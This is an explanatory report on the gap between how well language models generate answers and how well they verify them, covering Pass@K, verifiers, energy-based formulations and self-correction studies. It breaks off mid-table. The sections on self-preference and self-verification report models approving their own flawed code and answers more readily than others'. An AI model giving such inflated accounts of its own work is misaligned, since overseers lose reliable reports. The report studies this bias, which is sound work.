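# The generation–verification gap in autoregressive language models and whether energy-based formulations can close it

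## Generation, verification and the two meanings of the gap

A large language model is a neural network that writes text a small piece at a time. If it is given the same mathematics problem twice, it will often write two different solutions, and one may be right while the other is wrong. Using the model therefore involves two tasks, producing a correct solution and recognising it, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a model may write the right answer somewhere in a hundred attempts without giving any reliable sign of which attempt is correct. Researchers call this mismatch the generation–verification gap. It matters most when there is no known answer to compare against.

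Energy-based models, which predate modern language models, are one proposed remedy. In these models, a network assigns each possible answer an energy, a number that is low when the answer fits the question and high when it does not. To judge whether this helps, we first need to define "generation-verification gap", because the literature uses the term for at least two quantities that move in opposite directions.

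### Where the different answers come from

Almost all large language models are autoregressive. They write text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and they choose each token in the light of the ones before it. The chain rule of probability makes this possible. For a problem $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

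The probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the network only needs to compute those. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) notes that left to right is only one way to split up the joint probability. At each step, the network takes the problem and the answer so far as input and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

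*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes two common ways of picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it returns the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the answers diverge quickly. Suppose a solution runs to 200 tokens and the model gives its most likely token a probability of 99% at every step. The chance that a sample contains only the most likely tokens is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Most samples therefore include a less likely token somewhere, and every later token depends on it. Some of these less likely tokens only change the wording, while others swap a plus for a minus or start a different method of proof.

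Each complete answer sampled in this way is a *candidate*. Drawing more candidates can greatly increase the chance that at least one is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to repair. A single attempt fixed 15.9% of the bugs. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of them.

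### Pass@K, verifiers and best-of-N

Those two percentages have standard names. *Pass@1* is the chance that one sample is correct, and *Pass@K* is the chance that at least one of $K$ samples is correct. Researchers usually estimate Pass@K by drawing a larger number $n$ of candidates for each problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and working out how often a random handful of $K$ would contain at least one of them:

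$$\text{Pass@}K = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}\right].$$

With 10 candidates, 2 of them correct, Pass@1 is 20% and Pass@3 is already 53%.

Pass@K credits any correct answer, however the model reached it, and this weakness affects everything built on the metric. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large $K$ makes flawed reasoning more likely to produce a correct answer by chance, and recommends values between 2 and 32. On a four-option multiple-choice question, blind guessing reaches a Pass@16 of 99%. A high Pass@K therefore shows that the model's samples include correct final answers, but it is weaker evidence that they include correct reasoning.

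Generating many candidates is useful only if something chooses among them. A *verifier* is any function that takes a problem and a candidate and returns a score or a verdict of correct or incorrect. It can be a *reward model* (a network trained to score outputs), a second language model prompted to act as a judge, or a set of unit tests for a program. An *oracle verifier* is always right. In experiments, it is usually a comparison with a known answer; in formal mathematics, it can be the proof checker Lean. Oracle verifiers are mostly used for measurement, because anyone who already has the answer doesn't need the model.

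A verifier can do its work in two ways. In *best-of-N*, the program samples $N$ candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Alternatively, the program sets a threshold and keeps every candidate that scores above it. In that second case two error rates matter, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by exactly these: the true positive rate $\tau$, which is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and the *false positive rate* $\phi$, the share of incorrect candidates that it accepts. If a fraction $p$ of candidates is correct to begin with, the fraction correct among the accepted ones is

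$$\frac{p\,\tau}{p\,\tau + (1-p)\,\phi}.$$

If $p = 0.4$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $\phi = 0.3$, 67% of the accepted candidates are correct, up from 40%. If the false positive rate $\phi$ rises to 0.9, the verifier still accepts 90% of correct answers, but only 40% of the accepted candidates are correct, the same as without a verifier.

### Two quantities under one name

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, wanted to know when a language model can improve by learning from its own output, using its own judgments as the guide. They write $J(f)$ for the expected utility of a generator $f$, which is simply its accuracy when a correct answer counts 1 and an incorrect one 0. A verifier $g$ supplies a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$ for each candidate, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. Multiplying the generator's probabilities by these weights, and rescaling so that they sum to 1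 again, gives a reweighted generator $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ that favours whatever the verifier likes. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy this adds:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

If $w$ is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, reweighting simply discards the rejected candidates. A positive gap means that the verifier's scores contain information that plain sampling doesn't use but further training could.

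Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had a different purpose. They built Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect verifiers, and they needed a yardstick for what imperfect verification costs. Their success rate is the accuracy of the single candidate that the verifier scores highest, and their definition is

$$\text{gap} = \text{Pass@}K - \text{success rate}.$$

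Here a positive gap means that the model generated correct answers but the verifier failed to pick them. An oracle verifier brings the gap to zero.

A large gap is therefore good under one definition and bad under the other, so this report uses a separate term for each. *Verification gain* is the accuracy after a verifier filters or selects candidates minus the accuracy of a plain sample, as in Song and colleagues. *Selection shortfall* is Pass@K minus the accuracy of the selected candidate, as in Saad-Falcon and colleagues.

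Suppose a model has a Pass@1 of 40% and a Pass@100 of 90%. A verifier picks one of the 100 candidates for each problem, and its pick is correct on 60% of the problems. The verification gain is $60 - 40 = 20$ points and the selection shortfall is $90 - 60 = 30$ points. The table compares this verifier with some others that choose from the same candidates.

| Verifier | Selected answer correct | Verification gain | Selection shortfall |
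|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 90% | 50 | 0 |
| The verifier of the example | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| Choice at random | 40% | 0 | 50 |
| Worse than random | 30% | −10 | 60 |

Every row adds up to 50. That has to happen, because the accuracy of the selected candidate enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(\text{selected} - \text{Pass@1}) + (\text{Pass@100} - \text{selected}) = \text{Pass@100} - \text{Pass@1}.$$

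In the example, sampling raises the achievable accuracy by 50 points, and the verifier achieves 20 points of that gain, leaving a shortfall of 30. These figures describe a particular generator paired with a particular verifier, not the language model alone. The shortfall also depends on the number of candidates, $K$, so a paper can report a wider or narrower gap in this sense just by changing $K$. If a thousand samples raised Pass@K from 90% to 95% while the accuracy of the answers users receive stayed at 60%, the shortfall would grow to 35 points.

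The sum holds when the verifier selects one candidate from the same set that Pass@K counts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap this way, for a function that picks one of $n$ generations. The gap is positive if the pick is right more often than a single generation. The sum is not exact for the measurements of Song and colleagues. They draw 128 responses to each problem, keep those that pass a threshold or fall in the top share of scores, and average the accuracy of those they keep. Suppose 4 of the 128 responses are correct and the verifier ranks those 4 at the top. Best-of-128 gets the problem right, so there is no shortfall. But a filter that keeps the top 16 retains 12 wrong responses with the 4 right ones, for an accuracy of 25%. Since the accuracy before filtering is about 3%, the filter gains 22 points, while picking the single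 best response would gain 97.

Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, because models differ in how much they can improve, which matters in any comparison between them. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. The relative gap therefore divides the gain on each problem by the difference between a perfect score and the generator's accuracy on that problem, then averages over problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses a similar term, "verifier gain", for a measure based on the fraction of accepted candidates that are correct. That fraction is the accuracy someone would approach by resampling without limit until the verifier accepted a candidate. Verifier gain belongs with verification gain, and like the filtered figures, it does not combine exactly with a shortfall at some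 finite $K$.

### Answering compared with judging

A third, looser usage compares how often a model answers correctly with how often it judges answers correctly. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), for example, plots the two accuracies on the same axes. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complain that researchers speak of "the" gap in recall, reasoning, code and matters of taste without a shared vocabulary. They themselves study facts, where a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?", much as a person may recognise a name on a list that they could not recall.

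Generation and verification accuracy can't be compared directly, because guessing gives a different baseline for each. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it gave the right score 50% of the time. When they showed it a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, an average of 84%. This is 34 points above its generation accuracy, but tossing a coin would average 50% on verification, while guessing a final score would almost never be right. On a scale where coin-tossing counts as 0 and perfect judgment as 100, the 84% becomes 68.

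The floor also depends on the mix of candidates. A model that answers only 10% of a set of problems correctly can score 90% as a judge of its own answers by rejecting all of them, even if it cannot tell which are right. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more likely verdict. Even then, the result depends on how plausible the false candidates are. In their example, ruling out "Banana" as the capital of France is far easier than ruling out London.

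A good judging score is also a poor guide to the selection shortfall. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 88% of wrong ones, with each verdict independent of the others. Given 100 candidates of which only one is correct, it would accept about 12 wrong ones, and a random pick from all the candidates it accepted would be correct about 7% of the time. Comparing a model's answering with its judging can therefore show that the model holds some knowledge it does not produce, but it cannot replace measurements of either the gain or the shortfall.

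### Energy functions

LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, describe an *energy function* as a measure of compatibility between something observed and something to predict. For language models, it takes a problem $x$ and a candidate $y$ and returns one number $E(x,y)$, lower for better-matched pairs. Making a prediction then means finding a $y$ with low energy. Energies are in arbitrary units, but a standard formula, which Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, also take as their starting point, converts them into probabilities:

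$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x,y))}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp(-E(x,y')).$$

The exponential makes every term positive and gives lower-energy answers higher probability. The denominator $Z(x)$, the *partition function*, makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible 100-token answers.

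Choosing among candidates avoids that cost. For two candidates $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same problem,

$$\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} = \exp\big(E(x,y_2) - E(x,y_1)\big),$$

and $Z(x)$ has cancelled. The candidate with the lowest energy is the one with the highest probability, whatever $Z(x)$ may be. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, rely on exactly this step to rank solutions to mathematics problems. It works only within one problem, though. Since $Z(x)$ changes from problem to problem, an energy of 3 may be excellent for one and poor for another. Best-of-N needs no more than a ranking within each problem. A single acceptance threshold for all problems needs energies that are comparable across them, and training on rankings alone does not ensure that.

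The definition places few requirements on an energy function. Negating any verifier's score gives an energy, and the choice stays the same because the highest-scoring candidate becomes the lowest-energy one. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) writes both a model's confidence and majority voting, which selects the most common answer, as energies in this way. An ordinary language model also fits the definition, since Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, construct an exact correspondence between autoregressive and energy-based models.

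Calling a score an energy therefore cannot raise the verification gain or reduce the selection shortfall. If an energy-based method does either, the cause must be its training, the information it uses, or the way it searches for low energies. Researchers have used energies to score finished answers, to predict tokens by lowering an energy step by step, and to solve puzzles by minimizing an energy. Each method needs to be compared with an ordinary verifier or language model given the same data and computation, to establish whether it produces more correct answers and, if so, whether the energy is the reason.

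## Why a model may not recognise an answer it can produce

A language model may write a correct answer without being able to tell that it is correct. The model can sample a correct answer as long as it gives that answer some probability, but to recognise it, the model must distinguish it from the wrong answers it also writes. The basic training of a language model does not directly teach it to do this.

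### Likely text and correct text

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers feed it passages written mostly by people and adjust the network to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. For a passage $y$ of $T$ tokens that follows a context $x$, they minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Nothing in this formula measures truth, so if many people make the same mistake in writing, the model lowers $L$ by learning to predict the mistake. Probable answers are still often correct. For example, people write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" far more often than any other city. But the model can assign a wrong answer a higher probability than a correct one when a misconception is common or the correct solution uses an unusual method. Later training can reward correct answers, which raises their probability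 on the training problems but doesn't guarantee the same on new ones.

Asking the model for a verdict doesn't avoid the problem, because the verdict is also predicted text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had models choose the better of two responses, A and B. They scored response A by the probability that the next token was "A", divided by the total probability of "A" and "B". This score reflects the quality of the response only as far as training has made the model more likely to output the letter of the better response.

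Wataoka and colleagues then looked at perplexity, which is $\exp(L)$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so text with low perplexity is familiar to the model. They used conversations in which people had picked the better response. Four of the six open models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than the human judges did, and for those four it made little difference whether the judging model had written the response. The six models date from 2023, but Wataoka and colleagues found the same preference in Llama 2 and Llama 3.

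Drawing many samples makes the mismatch worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 2% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 30%. A hundred samples will include at least one right answer 87% of the time, so Pass@100 is high. But the verifier has to score that rare answer above all the wrong ones, including about thirty samples that give the same wrong answer. A verifier that follows the model's own probabilities will choose the common wrong answer. Pass@100 also counts right answers reached by faulty reasoning, which a careful verifier would reject.

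### Errors that writer and checker share

Suppose a model has learned the false rule that a 20% discount followed by a 20% increase restores the original price. It will write that a \$100 coat ends up at \$100, when the correct price is \$96. If it then checks its answer, it is likely to apply the same rule and approve it.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If their false positive rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept is

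$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim only 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12%. If their errors coincide completely, it is 20%, and the second judge catches no false claims that the first one missed.

Different language models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed on a third by chance. The paper also reports that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on claims that none of them had written, using simple classifiers to read the models'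 judgements from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

A consistency check misses some of these errors. If a judge accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", we can tell it has made an error without knowing which statement is true. But a judge that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent, so the check doesn't detect its error. Gorbett and colleagues found many shared errors of this kind.

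This result seems to conflict with *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which found that verifiers from a different family help considerably more than self-verification. The results probably differ because the verifiers in that study judged answers that models had generated. A model's wrong answers are ones to which it assigned high probability, so they are especially hard for that model to reject, more so than for a model trained differently. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Models that were better at solving also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family.

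A second possible reason why strong models gain so little from checking themselves is that they often check their work while producing an answer. The same study searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Many errors in the finished answers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek had therefore already passed one check by the same model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) similarly found that weaker generators' errors were easier to catch, so with a fixed verifier, these generators could approach the accuracy of stronger ones after filtering.

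### Self-preference

Models also tend to overrate their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own outputs above texts by other models or by people when human annotators consider them equally good. The study fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognising their own writing, and self-preference rose and fell with that ability. Wataoka and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that models give high scores to familiar text, including their own. The effect could be large. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response.

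Preferences between chat responses are partly a matter of taste, so Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check. In one test, models judged whether a piece of code would pass particular unit tests. The researchers divided the rate at which a judge wrongly approved its own failing code by the rate at which it wrongly approved failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to 1 for two of the three Gemma models. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge in this test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean many errors overall.

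These ratios do not show that GPT-5 favours code *because* GPT-5 wrote it. The bugs left in its programs are the ones it failed to detect while writing, and it may miss them again for the same reason. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains when they control for task difficulty and judge quality. But a control for general difficulty may not account for bugs that are hard for one model in particular. In a separate test of instruction following, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

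### The self-correction blind spot

A shared misconception implies that the model lacks the knowledge to find the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models also miss errors they have the knowledge to fix. It placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the inserted text gave the answer as 3. The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the error was in its own reply.

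Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic to real mistakes in multi-step mathematics.

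He proposes that the blind spot comes from the training data, because people's demonstrations of good answers rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several popular fine-tuning datasets, and the median example contained none. In two large datasets of text from reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were able to correct errors they had left uncorrected. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and sometimes a negative one.

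The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted, so it does not estimate how many of their own errors models could fix. Tsui therefore also took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. They might catch others under a different prompt, so this is a lower bound on the errors they have the knowledge to catch. But they missed about nine in ten even when the errors appeared to be someone else's, which is what shared misconceptions would produce. Both causes operate, and the blind spot that Tsui measured directly accounts for the smaller share of natural errors.

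### When checking is easier than solving

This conflicts with a popular view that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of Sudoku, where a filled grid is trivial to check but may take a long time to find. How far the view holds depends on the task, and particularly on what information in a candidate answer the checker can use.

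A subset-sum problem might ask whether some of the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2 add up to 9. Six numbers have 64 possible subsets, and a solver with no better method might have to try many of them. Checking a proposed answer of 4 and 5 only requires confirming that both are on the list and adding them. With 60 numbers there are about $10^{18}$ subsets, but checking a proposed answer takes at most 59 additions.

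Checking the answer to a word problem can mean solving the problem again. Suppose a shop sells 18 boxes of 24 pencils at 15 cents a pencil, gives 10% off the total and then pays \$20 in rent. The problem asks how much is left, and the proposed answer is \$38.32. To confirm it, the checker has to work out $18 \times 24 = 432$ pencils, \$64.80 before the discount, \$58.32 after it and \$38.32 after rent. If the candidate includes its working, the checker can go through it line by line, but still has to decide whether each line matches the problem. A model that misread the problem when solving it may well misread it again when checking.

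Some claims are even harder to check. Suppose a candidate answer consists of a route through 20 cities and the claim that no shorter route exists. Adding up the distances confirms the route's length, but there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible round trips, and the route itself does not show that none of the others is shorter. This is the travelling salesperson problem, which *Hallucination Stations* (2025) uses to argue that verification can take exponential time. The argument holds for checking exhaustively that a route is the shortest, but not for checking that it is shorter than a given length.

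The paper further argues that if a task takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, checking it will in general take at least as many. This doesn't follow. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the usual method takes about $n^3$ steps, but a checker can test a proposed product in about $n^2$ by applying it to a random vector, applying the two original matrices in turn to the same vector, and comparing the results. A few repetitions make a missed error very unlikely. For some other problems, no fast check is known.

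### What P versus NP implies for a trained network

Computer scientists study this difference through two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length $n$, such as $n^2$. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Subset-sum is in NP, with the chosen numbers as the certificate. It is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, and hence that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

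If P ≠ NP, no fixed network running for a polynomial number of steps can solve every subset-sum problem, while a very short program can check every proposed solution. But a network trained on text by gradient descent may not have learned to check solutions correctly. It may add long lists of numbers unreliably, or accept whatever looks like a typical solution.

The theory also concerns the hardest instances as problems grow without limit, whereas the six-number example is easy to solve with a 54-entry table that records which sums up to 9 are reachable as each number is added. Most questions people ask language models also have no certificate. A checker cannot establish that Paris is the capital of France by any calculation on the word "Paris"; it needs to know the same fact as the solver.

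*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) nonetheless assumes that language models find verifying easier than generating, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and that models are aligned with most people. But sharing a belief about computational complexity would not give a model the ability to check anything. Whether models can verify more easily than they generate has to be measured, and the measurements in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* partly agree with the theory. Verification helped most on Sudoku, a logic task whose answers are easy to check, and mathematics problems, and least on questions that require specialised or general knowledge. The gains on mathematics include grade-school word problems, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again. A second attempt can evidently still catch a mistake if the model does not repeat it.

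### Facts that a model recognises before it can state them

Models often recognise facts they cannot state, which is surprising because there is no shortcut for checking a factual answer. Davidson and colleagues separate this *factual* gap from two others. The *computational* gap arises when a solution takes more work to find than to check, as in subset-sum. They call finding such solutions "provably harder", which is true only if P ≠ NP. The *aesthetic* gap arises when someone can appreciate quality but not reproduce it, as when a model prefers a stronger model's writing to its own. The factual gap is the easiest of the three to trace to particular training examples, because an experimenter can invent a fact and control how often it appears in the training data.

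Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They then trained two models from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training data contained no questions. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could state each fact, accept the true version and reject a false one.

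In every model, verification accuracy rose before generation accuracy. For a time, a model could judge whether a proposed cure was correct well above chance, but could almost never name the cure itself. This gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted throughout in the small Phi-4 model. The training loss fell steadily while the gap opened and closed, so developers could not have detected the gap from the loss.

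The models then trained on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. Their ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. Larger models retained more, as did models that had trained on the facts for longer.

In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answers and trained the models on sentences with only the new version. The models switched to stating the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences never denied the old answer, so nothing in training taught the models to reject it. A verifier in this state cannot choose between the two answers when both are among the candidates.

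The tests on commercial models, whose training data is secret, used real facts that receive different amounts of coverage: S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models went through the same stages as the smaller models. With very little coverage they could neither state nor verify a fact, with more they could verify it but not state it, and with plenty they could do both. S&P 500 prices reached the last stage for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

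The models also made errors when judging statements. Averaged over the three kinds of fact, GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of true statements and rejected 64% of false ones. With higher reasoning effort, it accepted 90% of true statements but rejected only 61% of false ones, and it was no better at stating facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false share prices 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In one response about a lottery draw, a model noted that it had no database to consult, but accepted the numbers because it reasoned that statements in such prompts usually match the record. It therefore judged how plausible the question was, without any evidence about the draw.

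The multi-verse state also appeared in a natural setting, the weekly Billboard song chart. The researchers gave the models false pairings of song, rank and week, and asked whether each was true. The models rejected a random song from the top ten more often than one that had held the same rank in a nearby week. This difference was largest for songs one week away.

So in these experiments verification leads generation, whereas the self-verification studies found models approving their own mistakes. The findings are compatible because the studies used different kinds of false answers. Davidson and colleagues made most of theirs by altering true answers, for instance by changing a basketball score by up to ten points, while in self-verification the model generates the false answers itself.

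Suppose a model gives the true score of a game a probability of 1%, the most probable wrong score 5%, and a typical false score 0.01%. If its judgements simply followed these probabilities, it would rank the true score above a typical false one, because the true score is a hundred times more probable, and so it would appear to recognise the fact. But if asked to state the score, it would be right only 1% of the time, and if asked to choose among its own samples, it would pick the most probable wrong score. The chart experiment is consistent with this, since the models had most trouble rejecting the false answers that were closest to something they had learned.

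The source of the false answers may also help explain why Davidson and colleagues disagree with Song and colleagues, who found no gap for the model Qwen-2 on a set of factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that Qwen-2 had seen those facts often enough for generation to catch up with verification. But Song and colleagues also had the model score its own responses, which is harder than rejecting altered facts. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N selection, so their results do not show whether a model that recognises a fact could pick it out of its own samples. They also note that on other kinds of task, models can be better at generating answers than at verifying them, a pattern known as the Generative AI Paradox.

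## How accurately language models judge solutions

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure writing and judging side by side, in models and in people. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets covering tasks such as dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation and common sense. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and paid crowd workers judged whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model picked the correct response from a list. Workers also picked from the lists themselves and rated responses written by people, which gave a human score for both versions.

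On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models wrote better answers than people but was worse at picking the right answer, and on 7 of those, both models did this. On XSUM, a set of news articles to summarise, GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

The paradox is the claim that a model that writes as well as a person will judge less well than that person. This does not imply that a model judges less well than it writes. The wrong options were not the model's own samples, and newer models have long since overtaken both models tested. For practical purposes, it is more useful to ask whether a model's judgements can improve on its plain samples.

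### What base models gain from checking themselves

Song and colleagues measured this directly, as the verification gain. They used base models, which are trained only to predict text, because later training might have confounded the comparison. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 solutions to each of the 1,320 grade-school problems in GSM8K and 5,000 competition problems from MATH, then scored each of its solutions.

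The researchers compared three ways of scoring. In multiple-choice verification, the score is the probability the model assigns to the label "Correct". In chain-of-thought verification, the model writes out its reasons, then gives a score from 1 to 10 or a simple verdict. In tournament verification, the model compares solutions in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round.

The smallest models, including the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, could solve some of the problems but gained nothing from nearly all of these methods. The exceptions included the smallest Qwen-2 model, which gained 3.4 points from multiple-choice verification with a well-chosen threshold. Medium and large models always gained from chain-of-thought verification, but multiple-choice verification failed to improve some medium-sized models or made them worse.

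Among the models that gained accuracy from filtering, larger ones did not consistently gain more. On multiple-choice questions, the Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters gained 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points, respectively. The largest model had the fewest wrong answers to filter out, so its small gain doesn't show that it was a poor judge. For example, raising accuracy from 90% to 92% removes a fifth of a model's errors, while raising it from 40% to 46% removes only a tenth.

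The relative gain, which allows for this difference, did rise with pretraining compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to teach the model to predict text) when solutions were marked from 1 to 10. Each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount to the gain, so the points lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Song and colleagues offer this linear relationship as a conjecture. The slope differed between model families, and the pattern appeared only with some verification methods.

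When a model checks its own solutions, changing the model changes both the generator and the verifier. Experiments with the Llama 2 and Qwen-2 families therefore varied one while holding the other fixed. The gain from verification grew with the size of the verifier and shrank as the generator got larger, because a larger generator's remaining errors were harder to spot. A small model checking a larger one sometimes produced no gain.

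The type of task mattered as much as model size. On 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% without filtering and gained 17 percentage points with it. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing, even though such grids are easy to check. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing from filtering.

Different methods also caught different errors, and their scores correlated only weakly. Keeping only the solutions that passed all three checks (multiple-choice, mark and verdict) improved the largest Qwen-2 model by 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single check. How well a model judges solutions therefore depends partly on how the researcher asks it to.

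### Checking one's own answers and other models' answers

The results differ for models that have had further training, which are the ones most people use. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 37 models, including some trained by reinforcement learning to reason, on nine benchmarks. It first checked whether its measure, verifier gain, predicts actual improvement. In 144 pairings of a solver and a verifier, the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. Pairings with a higher verifier gain improved more, and verifier gain predicted the improvement more closely as the number of attempts rose.

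Models that were better at solving problems also judged solutions more accurately, but they did not gain more from judging their own solutions. The stronger solvers in this study accepted more of their own errors, but a strong solver can still score well as a judge of its own work because most of its answers are correct.

Training for reasoning improved the solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average, but it also raised their false positive rate on their own answers and reduced the gain from self-verification. However, it made them much more useful for judging answers from models in other families.

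The result seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that self-verification improved with scale, but they studied base models from older families. In the newer study, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 still improved somewhat with self-verification, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek barely improved, probably because they already check their answers while generating them.

### Detecting, locating and correcting errors

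A model could also use its judgement to repair a wrong answer instead of discarding it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides this into three abilities: detecting that a solution contains an error, locating the first wrong step, and producing a correct solution. Li tested three older models on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and examined how they handled their own wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers | Detected as wrong | Corrected when asked to check | Corrected after locating the error |
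|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
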